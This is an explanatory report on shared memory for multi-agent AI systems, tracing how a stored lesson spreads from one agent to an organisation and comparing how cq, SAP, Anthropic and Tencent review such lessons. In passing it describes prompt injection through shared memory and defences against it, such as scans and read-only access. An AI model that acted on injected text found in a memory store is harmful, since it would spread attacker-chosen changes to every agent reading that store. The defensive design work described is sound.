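# Shared memory in multi-agent AI systems: how learned knowledge spreads from one agent to an organisation, and how it can be checked

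## What is shared agent memory?

Shared agent memory is a collection of records, stored outside the agents' language models, that several AI agents can read and often write. One agent records something it learned while working, and another agent, perhaps in a different department months later, reads the record and acts on it. The records can be text files, database rows or entries in a search index. A collection that persists from one session to the next is called a memory store, and a reusable item that an agent records there from its work is called a lesson. Developers build memory stores so that agents do not each have to rediscover the same things, but wrong lessons spread through them in the same way as correct ones.

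### Why agents forget

*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a machine learning model coupled with a harness, the software that manages the model's context, tools and memory. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a user typically states a goal in ordinary language, and the agent then plans and acts with much less human oversight than earlier AI systems needed. A coding agent, for instance, may open files, query a database, run tests and edit the program until the tests pass.

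The model inside the agent draws information from its weights and its context window. The weights are the numbers that training produced, and they normally stay fixed while the agent works. The context window is the text the model can take in at one time, which includes the user's request, the files it has opened and the results of its tools. That text does not carry over to the next session by itself. In a blog post quoted by VentureBeat, the AI company Anthropic wrote that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". A survey by Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguishes a plain language model, which has a context window but no persistence, from an agent, which has external memory and keeps track of its state.

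*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) lists problems with solving this inside the model, whether through a longer context window or further training. The contents of even a long context window are lost when the session ends, and models use very long texts less reliably. Further training takes a lot of computation, may damage abilities the model already had, and offers no dependable way to undo a mistake. With an external store, someone can correct or delete a single record without changing the model. But external stores are prone to what the same survey calls functional forgetting, in which a record still exists but ranks so low in the search results that no agent finds it.

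### How a stored record changes what an agent does

Wilson (2026) gives "Our Postgres needs 30s timeout, not default 5s" as a typical piece of company knowledge in *Shared Agent Knowledge Commons*, a draft proposal from the company Mozilla.ai. Postgres is a widely used database program, and a timeout is how long another program waits for its answer before giving up. Suppose an agent on a company's reporting team learned this first, when its nightly sales report kept failing because the database took about 20 seconds to answer and the report timed out after 5. The agent raised the timeout to 30 seconds, and the report succeeded.

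In the first step, writing, the agent saves a short note about the timeout. The second step, retrieval, happens a week later, when the agent has to build a monthly report from the same database in a new session. The harness searches the store for records similar in meaning to the task. (Keyword search can help with exact names, version numbers and error codes.) In the third step, the harness places the note in the model's context, next to the user's request. The model now sets a 30-second timeout on its first attempt, although its weights have not changed.

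Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, put this into notation. Let $M_t$ be the contents of the store at time $t$, $o_t$ what the agent currently observes, and $Q$ the task. A retrieval function $R$ picks out the relevant memory $m_t$, and the agent's policy $\pi$, the rule that turns its inputs into an action, produces the action $a_t$:

$$m_t = R(M_t, o_t, Q), \qquad a_t = \pi(o_t, m_t, Q)$$

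Writing takes two operations. Formation, $F$, turns raw material from the work, $\phi_t$ (tool outputs, reasoning, feedback), into possible memories. Evolution, $E$, then fits them into the store by merging duplicates, settling conflicts or dropping what has little use:

$$M_{t+1} = E(F(M_t, \phi_t))$$

With one agent, $M$ lets past work affect that agent's later actions. If two agents use the same $M$, material from the first agent's work can change what the second does, without the two exchanging a message.

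The second agent receives all this as text, so it needs a way to tell how much authority each part has. AAIF's *Agent memory*, an overview from the Agentic AI Foundation, separates source material, memory and instruction. A web page is a source, and a note that an agent drew from it may become a memory. Neither should be treated as an approved instruction just because it has been kept. All three can appear in the same context window, and the model can tell them apart only if the harness labels them.

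### Events, facts and workflows

The reporting agent's night could produce three kinds of record. The first describes an event: on 3 March the sales report failed after 5 seconds and succeeded with a limit of 30. The second states the fact that the reporting team's database needs a 30-second timeout. The third is a workflow, a stored procedure for a kind of task: set the timeout to 30 seconds, run the query, then check that the report has no empty columns. Research papers call these episodic, semantic and procedural memory, terms that Hu and colleagues connect to the psychologist Endel Tulving's classification of human memory.

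*When AI Agents Learn from Each Other* (2026), a study of agent communities around the OpenClaw platform, found that many agents had settled on storing three kinds of memory separately: raw observations in daily log files, long-term insights in one curated file, and reusable procedures in "skill" files. Shared default settings may partly explain why so many agents used the same arrangement.

Each kind has a different weakness. An event record preserves the circumstances, but it is long, and much of it will be irrelevant to the next task. A fact is short and easy to reuse because it leaves out the circumstances, but a later reader may need them to know whether the fact still applies. Workflows affect behaviour most directly, but *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* points out that they also lock in the assumptions of the original job, such as a particular version of a tool. Whether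 something is a fact or a workflow depends on how it is used, since the same sentence can serve as a fact in one session and as an instruction in another.

### Individual, team and organisational stores

An individual store, which Wilson compares to a personal notebook, is readable by one agent or its user. A team store serves a defined group of agents. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) recommends that agents read the team store at the start of every session and write to it at the end, so that a series of separate runs can work as a team even though none of them retains anything. An organisational store is open to all of an organisation's agents.

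Developers have not settled on names for these levels. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) uses the terms agents, fleets (groups of agents that work together) and tenants (customers of a hosted service, typically companies). *CoMem* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) has only a private layer and a collective pool.

| Source | One agent | A team | An organisation | Wider still |
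|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | local | sub-tenant of the remote store | remote | global commons |
| Margalit and colleagues | agent-local | fleet, or team-shared | tenant-global | none |
| Chard and colleagues | private | organizational | organizational | community |
| Yu and colleagues | private | collective pool | none | none |

The term "global" needs the most care because its scope varies. Wilson uses it to mean public, beyond any one company. Tenant-global memory is shared only within one company. The "global shared memory bank" in *Learning to Share* (2026) connects teams of agents working in parallel on one task, so it is a team store.

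The idea of a common memory is older than AI agents. *Hivemind* (2026) traces it to Wegner's 1987 work on transactive memory, in which members of a group know who knows what and so need not all know everything, and to Stein's 1995 work on organisational memory. Early frameworks for teams of language-model agents had little shared memory. Each agent kept a local memory and sent messages to the others, and many systems discarded the history after each task. By January 2024, MetaGPT, a framework whose agents play roles in software development, had a global pool where every agent could search the records of the group's work, according to *Exploring Large Language Model based Intelligent Agents* (2024). Gao and Zhang's 2024 system stored pairs of prompts and answers in a shared pool and retrieved relevant ones to improve later responses, as *The AI Hippocampus* (2026) describes. In 2025, Rezazadeh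 and colleagues combined private and shared stores with changing access rights. Shared memory reached companies in 2026, and one system for coding agents had processed 900 contributed lessons by July 22, according to *Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026). Most real systems now combine local memory with selective sharing, as *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (2026) observes.

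### The timeout lesson moves up

Promotion, which Wilson calls graduation, means copying a lesson from a store with fewer readers to one with more. A candidate is a lesson that has been proposed for promotion but not yet accepted. The admission policy is the rule for deciding whether to promote a candidate. *When Not to Write Memory* (Qi, Xu and Li, 2026) describes a policy with three possible outputs: promote the candidate, reject it or send it to a human reviewer. A policy may also hold a candidate back until there is more evidence.

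Suppose the reporting team has eight agents that all use the same slow database. Promoting the timeout lesson to the team store is a good idea because the other seven agents can then avoid a failure that the first one had to work through.

The company has 200 agents in all, and the lesson is next saved in the organisational store, where agents on other teams can take "our" to mean their own team's. An agent on the checkout team reads that "our Postgres" needs 30 seconds and raises the time limit behind the company's payment page from 5 seconds to 30. Before the change, a stuck payment quickly produced an error message and the customer tried again. Now the customer waits half a minute on a frozen page. Nobody wrote anything false, but a lesson that was right for the reporting team is wrong for the checkout team.

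In June the reporting team upgrades its database, and queries that took 20 seconds now take 2. The lesson is out of date even for that team, where it began. The reports still run, but when the database fails, the agents wait 30 seconds before detecting it.

The difference between a lesson's scope and a record's access level explains what happened. The scope of a lesson is the set of conditions under which it holds, in this case the reporting team's database before the June upgrade. The access level of a record is the set of agents that may read or write it. Promotion raised the access level, but the scope stayed as narrow as before, and the text did not state it. The two ideas are easy to confuse, partly because researchers use "scope" for both. Margalit and colleagues use it for what this report calls the access level, while Qi and colleagues use it for conditions such as the task, code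 repository, software version and environment.

Knowing where the lesson came from would also have helped the checkout agent. A lesson's provenance is the record of who wrote it, when, on what evidence, and who approved it. *Architecture*, a documentation page for the software that grew out of Wilson's proposal, includes a sample record with an identifier for the proposer and, for each promotion, the approver's name and the time. Lineage is the part of provenance that links a lesson to the earlier records or sources behind it. Here it would link the organisational record to the team's copy, and that copy to the note about one failed report on 3 March. Seeing that chain would at least have given the checkout agent grounds to doubt that the advice applied to a payment page.

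### Why the level matters

A mistake in an individual store affects one agent, but AAIF notes that a single bad write to a shared store can reach several later agents or users. A rough estimate of the damage multiplies four quantities: the number of agents that can read the record, the share of them for whom it is wrong, the chance that such an agent retrieves it and acts on it, and the harm done each time. Promotion increases the number of readers, and the timeout case shows that it can also increase the share for whom the record is wrong. Before the upgrade, the lesson was wrong for none of the team's 8 agents, but it may be wrong for all 192 others. If one in ten of those 192 acts on it, about 19 services end up with a bad setting. The estimate leaves out any agent that reads the lesson and writes a new one based on it.

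The benefits grow with the number of readers too. *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (2026) describes a company that lowers the largest mismatch its agents may accept from EUR 250 to EUR 100. If every agent has its own copy of the rule, someone has to find and change each copy, and until then different agents will treat the same case differently. If the agents share one organisational record, the rule only has to be changed once. According to *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026), shared memory avoids duplicated work but exposes every reader to stale or inconsistent entries, especially where provenance and access control are missing.

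The right amount of checking therefore depends on the level. Suppose an engineer needs an hour to find and fix each bad setting, and a person needs ten minutes to review a candidate. In the organisational store, an error as bad as the timeout lesson would take 19 hours to fix. Even if only one candidate in fifty were that bad, a reviewer who reliably caught such errors would prevent about 23 minutes of repair work per candidate, which is more than the review takes. In a private notebook, the same error would take up at most an hour of one user's time, so review would prevent little more than a minute of work per note, which is less than the review takes.

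## How do working systems pass lessons upward?

Mozilla.ai, SAP, Anthropic and Tencent have each built software that carries lessons from one agent to many, but they differ in who or what checks those lessons. In Mozilla.ai's software, a human reviewer decides which lessons the rest of a company can read. SAP's system requires the contributing developer's permission, after which all checks are automated. Anthropic and Tencent provide shared stores with access controls, and customers largely decide how much review a lesson gets.

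### The design of cq

Wilson's proposal grew into cq, an open-source project made up of a plugin for coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, and a server that a company can run for all its agents. Lessons are planned to move from the local store to the organisation's remote store, and then to the public global commons. Wilson separates these tiers to keep local stores small and specific to one agent's work, and to limit the public store to knowledge that is useful well beyond the company it came from.

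An agent using cq searches before it acts. In an example from *Architecture*, a developer asks for a connection to the payment service Stripe. The agent finds nothing in its local store, but the company's store returns a lesson about rate limits, the cap on how many requests Stripe accepts in a given time. According to the lesson, a program that exceeds the cap gets a reply with status code 200, which normally means success, and the error is in the body of the reply. A program that checked only the code would then treat a refused request as a successful one. In the example, the agent reads the lesson and handles the error correctly at the first attempt. (The lesson is only an illustration: Stripe's real service answers excess requests with 429, an error code.)

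If the agent then finds another undocumented behaviour, it can propose a lesson of its own. In the first check, software looks for personal data, bias towards a vendor, poor quality and prompt injection, which is text written to take control of a model that reads it. Wilson wants software to search for personal data because regulators do not trust people to spot it reliably when they review a lot of text quickly.

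After the lesson enters the local store, someone can nominate it for the company's store, which starts a second round of checks. Software checks whether the lesson is factually consistent and whether it would reveal anything about the company's security, then a human reviewer approves or rejects it. Moving it to the public store requires another human decision, after someone has removed the company's own details. People who don't work within a company can nominate lessons for the public store directly. The last check comes at retrieval, when a lesson should carry a warning if other agents have disputed it, it is getting old or confidence in it is low.

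Agents do not always propose a lesson while they are working. In Wilson's example, an agent works only on the fix during a 40-minute hunt for an obscure configuration problem, and the lesson is easier to see afterwards. A developer can therefore type `/cq:reflect` at the end of a session. The agent then reviews its errors, dead ends and solutions and lists possible lessons, and the developer approves, edits or dismisses each one.

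### What Mozilla.ai has built so far

Much of this is still a plan. *cq*, an independent review of the code, examined a version from no later than May 2026. That version had the local store, the search tools and the queue for human reviewers, and its server showed agents only lessons that a reviewer had approved. But the code for proposing and searching called no filter for personal data or prompt injection, and Mozilla.ai had not built the identity system or the route to a public store. *First Line of Defense for cq* describes one addition, a check named VIBE✓ that helps review lessons before they enter shared memory. In the reviewed version, this check was part of the instructions for `/cq:reflect`, so the agent applied it to its own candidate lessons before showing them to the developer.

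The local tier also works differently from the plan. Once a company has connected its agents to a server, a proposed lesson goes straight into the server's review queue. If the server cannot take it, the local store keeps it until the agent next starts, when cq sends it to the server and deletes the local copy. Other agents still cannot read the lesson until a reviewer approves it, but it no longer has to prove useful to one agent first, and the reviewers get every proposal. If each of the 200 agents in the timeout example proposed one lesson a week, at ten minutes a review, reviewing them would take about 33 hours a week.

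The public tier exists in a limited form. According to *cq exchange*, the announcement of a store hosted by Mozilla.ai, any agent can search the commons for free, but only Mozilla.ai can add to it. The company was still building a way for outsiders to nominate lessons, and private spaces where organisations could keep their own knowledge on the hosted service. In late November 2026, *Architecture* still placed the global tier outside the current proof of concept, and the project's *Introduction* describes the project as 0.x, with breaking changes expected. An outside agent's lesson therefore cannot yet enter the commons by the route Wilson proposed.

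### What a cq record contains

A lesson stored in cq is called a "knowledge unit". *Schema*, the specification for version 0.3.1, requires an identifier, at least one topic tag and three pieces of text: what happened, why it matters and what to do. For the timeout lesson, the text could be: the nightly sales report failed after 5 seconds; the reporting team's database takes about 20 seconds to answer; programs querying it should wait 30 seconds. Optional fields hold the programming languages and frameworks involved, the creator, a confidence value, the number of confirmations and the dates of the first observation and the last confirmation. A unit can also include flags reporting it as stale, incorrect or a duplicate, and a pointer to a newer unit that replaces it.

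The standard fields cover little of a lesson's scope. They have no place for a team or an environment, so whoever writes the timeout lesson has to put "reporting team" in the text or the tags. The sample record in *Architecture* includes an environment, an expiry rule and a count of the organisations behind the confirmations, but the specification has none of these as standard fields. A company can add its own fields, but other companies' software may not understand them. A separate review record contains the reviewer's name and the time of the decision.

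The missing count of organisations matters because cq's design, as described in *Architecture*, gives more weight to a lesson confirmed by 3 agents from 3 independent organisations than to one confirmed by 800 agents from 2. Wilson worries about companies pushing self-serving advice such as "Always use our API", and a company with many agents could easily produce many confirmations.

The published arithmetic gives the opposite result. A lesson starts with a confidence of 0.5. Each confirmation adds 0.1 and each flag subtracts 0.15, within limits of 0 and 1. Three confirmations therefore raise a lesson to 0.8, and five raise it to the maximum of 1.0. The lesson from two organisations, with 800 confirmations, gets the higher score. A server could use the access key to identify who sent each confirmation, but the formula doesn't use that information. Even independent confirmations may not be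 good evidence.

Confidence affects which lesson an agent reads first. In the code that *cq* covers, the local search ranks lessons by relevance multiplied by confidence. *Schema* defines relevance as a weighted sum:

$$r = 0.55\,d + 0.15\,l + 0.15\,f + 0.15\,p$$

Here $d$ is the number of topic tags that the search and the lesson share, divided by the number of different tags in the two lists together. The other three terms, for the programming language, the framework and the general pattern of the task, are each 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

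Suppose the company's store ranks lessons in the same way. The checkout agent is working in Python and searches for "postgres", "database" and "payments". The timeout lesson is tagged "postgres", "database" and "timeout", so two of the four different tags match, and its relevance is 0.55 × 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.425. The checkout team also has a new lesson, that payments should time out after 5 seconds. Its tags match the search exactly, so its relevance is 0.55 + 0.15 = 0.70. While both lessons have the starting confidence of 0.5, the checkout lesson ranks first. But once four agents on the reporting team have confirmed the timeout lesson, each correctly for that team's work, its confidence rises to 0.9. It then scores 0.425 × 0.9 = 0.38, against 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.35 for the checkout lesson, and moves ahead. The checkout agent would probably receive both, since a search returns up to five lessons by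 default, but the wrong one would be at the top.

Flags lower a lesson's ranking without deleting it. A lesson with a confidence of 1.0 reaches zero after seven flags. An agent that flags a lesson can add an explanation, but cq keeps that text on the server and never passes it to other agents. This closes one route for prompt injection, but it also prevents the next agent from reading why the lesson was wrong. Mozilla.ai plans to retire lessons that no agent has searched for or confirmed within a set period, while keeping a record of where they came from.

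### SAP's shared memory for coding agents

In cq, an agent or a developer has to decide that a lesson is worth proposing. *Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents*, by two developers at the software company SAP, treats this as a weakness, because an agent whose goal is to finish a coding task may never make the proposal. SAP's system instead starts the process whenever certain files change.

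In each project, the coding assistant keeps notes in a set of text files, and SAP's software holds a copy of them for comparison. After the assistant edits a file, a script checks whether it is one of the notes files. When the assistant finishes its task, another script compares the notes with the copy and extracts the changes, along with five lines of surrounding text on each side and the headings above them. The software then asks the developer for permission and sends nothing without it. SAP's team considered comparing the files on a central server but decided against it because the server would have had to store contributors' raw notes or keep receiving large parts of them.

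The agent no longer has to decide to share a lesson, but it still has to write the lesson down, because SAP's system can only capture what is in the agent's notes. Developers therefore have to configure the agent to record reusable lessons in the right files.

After the developer agrees, a language model rewrites the change as questions and answers, with a working example and caveats if the notes contain them. It may produce several of these memories from one change, or none. Its instructions forbid it to add claims that the notes do not support. SAP chose the question form because agents searching for help usually have a problem to solve, and a raw note may be worded very differently from that problem.

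The timeout lesson might become the question "What timeout does our Postgres database need?" with the answer "30 seconds". Whether the checkout agent could tell that this does not apply to payments depends on the original note. If the note was under the heading "Reporting database", the system keeps the heading with it, and the heading could end up in the question or the caveats. The system also records the contributor's team under a pseudonym, but uses this only for governance and does not show it to the agent that retrieves the memory.

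A security scan then looks for six kinds of problem: risky software dependencies, passwords and other secrets, unsafe code, personal or internal information, dangerous commands, and claims that the notes don't support. The system drops a memory if the scan finds even one serious problem, and rewrites it with a warning if the problems are milder. It cannot hold a doubtful memory for a person to check, so once the contributor has agreed, the review burden (the share of candidates that go to a human reviewer) is zero. The system also discards the scan's findings after acting on them, which makes it harder to find out later why it changed a memory.

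SAP's team tested the scan on 56 invented memories, 33 with a planted risk and 23 harmless, and ran the set three times. Across the 168 decisions, the scan never accepted a planted risk without removing it or adding a warning, and it blocked a harmless memory only once. But the developers wrote the cases themselves, no case involved an attacker adapting to the scan, and the set didn't separately test unsupported claims. The sample is also small. Even if real risks were just like the 33 in the test, a scan that misses 5 percent of them would have nearly a one-in-five chance of catching all 33.

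The duplicate check compares each new memory with the five most similar ones in the store. It can accept or clarify the memory, reject it as a repeat or as having little value, and link it to related memories. None of these steps shows whether the lesson is right. SAP's team acknowledges that the software that edits the memory did not solve the original problem and has not tried the advice elsewhere, so a wrong memory that does not look suspicious can pass every check.

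### How votes change SAP's trust score

After that, the system relies on feedback from readers. Each memory has a trust score from 0 to 10. A working example is worth 2 points, caveats are worth 1, and a recent memory gets 1 more, which starts to shrink after 30 days and is gone after two years. Votes from agents can contribute up to 4 points and votes from people up to 2. Each account has one vote per memory as an agent and one as a human.

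A plain percentage would be misleading when there are few votes, because a single upvote would count as 100 percent approval. SAP's formula therefore mixes the votes with a neutral starting assumption:

$$B = \frac{vR + mC}{v + m}$$

The number of votes is $v$, and $R$ is the share of them that are upvotes. $C$ is the share to assume before anyone has voted, which SAP sets at 0.5, and $m$ is the weight of that assumption. For agents $m$ is 10, so the assumption counts as much as ten imaginary votes, five up and five down. For people $m$ is 3. The system multiplies $B$ by the points available, 4 for agents and 2 for people. A few cases for agent votes show how it behaves:

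| Agent votes | Share of upvotes | $B$ | Points out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none yet | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 100% | 0.62 | 2.46 |
| 3 | 0% | 0.38 | 1.54 |
| 30 | 100% | 0.88 | 3.50 |
| 100 | 90% | 0.86 | 3.45 |
| 100 | 0% | 0.05 | 0.18 |

A new memory with an example and caveats starts at 7.0: the 4 fixed points, plus 2 from the neutral assumption about agents and 1 from the neutral assumption about people. Three upvotes from agents and one from a person raise it only to 7.71. Someone with a few accounts therefore cannot inflate a score much, although a large group of accounts working together still could.

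The damping also slows the fall of a bad memory's score. Suppose the timeout lesson has an example and caveats, and 20 agents have voted it down with none in favour. $B$ is 5/30, or 0.17, so the agents' votes contribute 0.67 points and the total, with no human votes yet, is 5.67. No number of downvotes can take the lesson below 4 in its first month. A correct memory without an example or caveats starts at exactly 4, so a lesson that every voter has rejected can score higher than a correct one that nobody has rated. The score partly measures how fully someone wrote the memory up. SAP's team has not checked the score against success in later tasks, and describes no score at which the system withdraws a memory.

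By 22 July 2026, selected teams at SAP had sent in 900 contributions. Of these, 483 (54 percent) produced at least one memory each, for a total of 1,144, and the other 417 produced none. The system's logs did not record which step had stopped those 417, but developers looked at some of them and found that almost all repeated existing knowledge. If the same is true of the rest, nearly half of the contributions contained nothing new. This fits the idea that agents and developers keep rediscovering the same things, although some repeats may come from one person editing the same note twice.

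These numbers are good evidence that the system can collect lessons from everyday work, but not that the lessons help. SAP's team has not yet reported whether agents retrieve the right memories, whether the memories improve their performance on later tasks, or how quickly the memories go out of date.

### Anthropic's stores and dreaming

Anthropic offers memory stores in Claude Managed Agents, its hosted service for running agents. A store is a collection of text files. A developer can attach up to eight stores to a session when it starts, according to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*. Each store appears to the agent as a folder, and the agent reads and writes there with the same tools it uses for other files.

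For each store, the developer chooses read-only or read-write access, and read-write is the default. The file system enforces the choice, so an agent with read-only access cannot change the store, even if a malicious web page prompts it to try. When several agents have read-write access to the same store, each can read what the others write. The service has no built-in approval step, so under the default setting any of these agents can add anything to the shared store.

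Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* gives an example of a more cautious arrangement, in which agents can only read the organisation-wide store but can both read and write to a separate store for each user. The reporting agent would save its timeout note in the user's store, and a person or program with the right permission would have to copy it into the organisation's store. The company has to decide for itself when that should happen.

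Every change to a file creates a version that no one can edit, with a record of the session that made the change. Anthropic keeps old versions for 30 days, and the recent versions of existing files for longer. To undo a change, a developer writes the old text back. A separate operation erases sensitive text from an old version but keeps the record of who changed what and when.

Duplicates and contradictions build up in notes from many separate sessions. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a process for cleaning them up, called dreaming. A developer selects a store and 1 to 100 transcripts of past sessions. Over minutes or hours, a model merges duplicates, replaces outdated entries, adds patterns it has found across the sessions and puts the result in a new store, leaving the original unchanged. The developer can review the new store and then attach it to future sessions or delete it.

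Dreaming can also promote lessons. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), it can find recurring mistakes, workflows that several agents have converged on and preferences common to a team. If many agents use the new store, a lesson can reach them from one agent's transcript without any agent having proposed it. Customers can review the changes first or let dreaming update memory automatically, in which case other agents may use the lesson before any person has seen it. Review is also harder than in cq, where a reviewer considers one lesson at a time. After a dream, the reviewer has to compare a whole reorganised store, which can hold up to 10,000 files, with the old one.

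When entries contradict each other, dreaming keeps the latest value. This would help the reporting team after its June upgrade, because new transcripts would show that queries now take 2 seconds. But suppose the store contains a 30-second timeout from the reporting team and a later 5-second timeout from the checkout team. If neither note names its team, they look contradictory, although each is right for its own team. Keeping only the later value would bring back the failure that the reporting agent had fixed in March. A developer can give dreaming general instructions, such as to keep different teams' settings apart. Instructions to change a particular sentence usually have no effect, so the developer has to make those changes directly in the new store.

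Anthropic's customers have reported large gains. The Japanese online retailer Rakuten reported that memory reduced first-pass errors by 97 percent, cost by 27 percent and delay by 34 percent. Wisedocs, which built a system for verifying documents, reported that memory made verification 30 percent faster. Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, reported that completion rates in its own tests rose about sixfold with dreaming, which is still a research preview. A sixfold rise would mean that the agents had completed at most about 17 percent of the tasks without it. Anthropic's announcements do not describe the tasks or how the companies made the comparisons. The figures also do not separate the benefit of sharing lessons between agents from that of one agent remembering its own work.

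### Tencent's Team Memory

In August 2026, the Chinese technology company Tencent added Team Memory to its open-source memory project for agents, which lets all of a team's agents draw on the same material. Open Source For You's *Tencent Cloud Open Sources TencentDB Agent Memory v2.0* dates the stable release of version 2.0.0 to 3 August.

*Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team* (Kerner, 2026) describes a system that stores four kinds of material. Chat Memory holds preferences, facts and decisions from past conversations. Skills are workflows from completed jobs. The LLM-Wiki turns documents into linked pages, and the Code-Graph records which parts of a program depend on which others, so an agent can see what a change might break. Each agent receives only the items that suit its role. A research agent might get market studies, while a coding agent gets the Code-Graph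 and the product documents.

A new item is private to its owner, who can open it to the team, restrict it to certain users, roles or agents, or assign it to a single agent. The timeout lesson would therefore stay private until someone decided to share it. Skills also go through a review before they are shared. Tencent Cloud's press release *TencentDB Agent Memory Tops 20,000 GitHub Stars in 90 Days* (2026) describes a developer's troubleshooting skill that the rest of the team can use after a review, but does not explain who reviews it or what they look for.

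Within hours of the launch, practitioners were asking on the social network X what would happen when a shared fact was wrong. Blake Murphy asked how Tencent would handle correction and expiry. Austin Green asked which agent's memory would take precedence if two agents had recorded contradictory facts about the same part of a program. Virgil Maro thought the hard part was deciding what agents should never write down. Kerner found in Tencent's documentation an owner, a version and a status for each item, but no procedure for correcting or expiring a fact that other agents had already used, or for settling a disagreement.

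Tencent Cloud's press release, published six days after Kerner's article, describes the governance features in some detail and adds that each item has a usage history, but it does not answer the practitioners' questions. If the timeout lesson turned out to be wrong for the checkout team, the usage history might help the lesson's owner find the agents that had used it. Someone would still have to notice the error, and then find and undo the changes those agents had made to settings.

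Kerner also reports Tencent's finding that accuracy on its own benchmark rose from 48 to 76 percent after the company added a lasting summary of who the user is and how they work. That test concerned an agent's memory of its user, so it is not evidence about sharing between agents.

### Who checks what

None of the four companies describes testing a lesson on a new task before other agents can read it. The checks they describe mostly cover safety, duplicates and access, and it is largely up to people to judge whether a lesson is true and where it applies. The table describes cq as the independent review found it, without the filters that Mozilla.ai has only planned.

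| System | Who proposes a lesson | Who approves it | Checks before sharing | Ways to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cq | An agent, or a developer using `/cq:reflect` | A human reviewer | The reviewer's judgement; with `/cq:reflect`, also a safety check by the agent | Flags lower its rank; a newer lesson can replace it |
| SAP | Software, when the assistant's notes change | The contributing developer, then automated checks | Enough context to reuse it, security and privacy risks, duplicates | Downvotes lower its trust score; no automatic withdrawal described |
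| Anthropic's memory stores | Any agent with write access | Nobody, unless the customer adds a review | Write permission only | A developer deletes the file or writes an earlier version back |
| Anthropic's dreaming | A model that reads past sessions | The developer, or nobody if updates are automatic | Duplicates and contradictions | The developer discards the new store, or edits or deletes the file |
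| Tencent's Team Memory | Software that extracts items from conversations, documents, code and finished jobs | The owner, with a review for Skills | Access rights; no published criteria for the review | Each item has a version and a status; no correction procedure described |

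## When does sharing help, and what should stay local?

In experiments, shared memory helps most when agents work on the same task or when one agent has information that another needs. It helps less, and sometimes does harm, when the agent reading a lesson has a different role from the agent that wrote it or runs on a different model. To separate the benefit of sharing from the benefit of an agent remembering its own work, an experiment can give the same agents the same tasks and change only what they share.

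### Agents working on the same task

The simplest case for sharing is a task that no agent can finish alone. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), an agent needed a value that its partner would write to a shared store. When the experimenters made the store private and changed nothing else, no trial ended with both agents succeeding, even with recent models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5. The agents used the private store more than the shared one (6.2 operations per agent versus 5.0 in one version of the experiment, and 8.5 versus 5.3 in the other) because they kept checking for a value that never arrived.

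Most teams of agents already have planned handoffs, where one agent passes certain results to the next. *CoMemBench* (2026) kept those handoffs and varied how much else the agents could see of each other's work. On tasks in software repositories, success rose from 0 to 16 percent when agents could see everything, but the isolation score, which measures how well the system keeps agents' information separate, fell from 89.4 to 71.9. Ready-made memory systems showed the same trade-off. A-Mem reached 18.4 percent success with an isolation score of 63.9, while PlugMem scored 91.3 for isolation and completed none of the tasks.

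*Learning to Share* examines whether filtering what enters shared memory can keep the benefit of sharing while removing some of the clutter. Three teams of agents work on the same task in parallel, and a model then produces a final answer from their results. Without shared memory, the teams often run the same web search or write the same piece of code. With it, a model summarises each step in 15 to 20 words. If the step enters the shared memory, the other teams see the summary and can open the full result. The memory lasts for only one task, so the experiment cannot show how long lessons stay useful.

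A small language model, the controller, answers yes or no for each step after seeing the task, the existing summaries and the new step. Nobody can label in advance which steps other teams will need, so the researchers trained the controller on how whole runs turned out. Each decision receives the credit

$$\hat{A}_t = \frac{R - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta u_t$$

where $R$ is the reward for the run, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and the spread of rewards over several runs of the same task. The term $u_t$ is 1 if a team later opened the entry and the run earned some reward, and 0 otherwise, so $\beta$ is a bonus for entries that teams used. Training also included a penalty for admitting steps. Without the penalty, the controller admitted 99 percent of them.

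The researchers tested the system with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, and GAIA, a set of questions that need several steps and tools:

| What enters the shared store | Steps saved (AssistantBench) | AssistantBench score | Time per task | GAIA score | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared store | none | 24.0 | 1,389 s | 47.9 | 1,005 s |
| Every step | 100% | 23.0 | 784 s | 44.2 | 967 s |
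| Steps chosen by an untrained model | 44% | 25.7 | 856 s | 45.8 | 853 s |
| Steps chosen by the trained controller | 85% | 26.7 | 882 s | 49.1 | 792 s |

Sharing saved time in every version, but its effect on accuracy depended on the filter. On GAIA's 165 questions, teams that shared everything answered six fewer questions correctly than they did without sharing. With the trained controller filtering what was shared, they answered two more correctly, a gain that could easily be luck. The gain was about nine answers with a weaker model, Qwen3-32B, and sharing also helped when the researchers used two, five or ten teams.

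The untrained model filtered more strictly than the controller but did worse. It discarded more than half of the steps, while the controller discarded 15 percent. Teams also did worse when their lead agents chose what to share, scoring 27.9 on GAIA with Qwen3-32B, compared with 30.4 when the controller chose. The researchers suspect that a lead agent concentrates on its own attempt at the task rather than on what other teams will need. If the same is true of lasting lessons, that is a reason not to let an agent decide alone which of its lessons to promote.

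### Lessons from a different agent

An organisation's agents may use different models and harnesses. In *EpiCon*, Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026) tested whether lessons learned with one model and harness still help when either is changed. They built a bank of lessons from 1,000 questions about documents, charts, maps and mathematical diagrams, using OpenAI's Codex as the harness and Qwen3.8-27B as the model. They then froze the bank and gave it to two other systems. In the system with the same harness but a different model, the average score over eleven benchmarks rose by 3.2 points. In the system with the same model but a harness from DeepSeek, the average rose by 4.2 points.

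Next, the researchers let one harness add lessons to a bank that the other had built, then retested the original builder. Codex's average rose 2.1 points to 55.7, and the average for DeepSeek's harness rose 3.2 points to 56.6. But the enlarged bank drew on 2,000 questions instead of 1,000, and Zeng and colleagues did not compare it with a bank that the builder had enlarged by itself. Some of the gain may therefore have come from having more lessons rather than from sharing them between harnesses.

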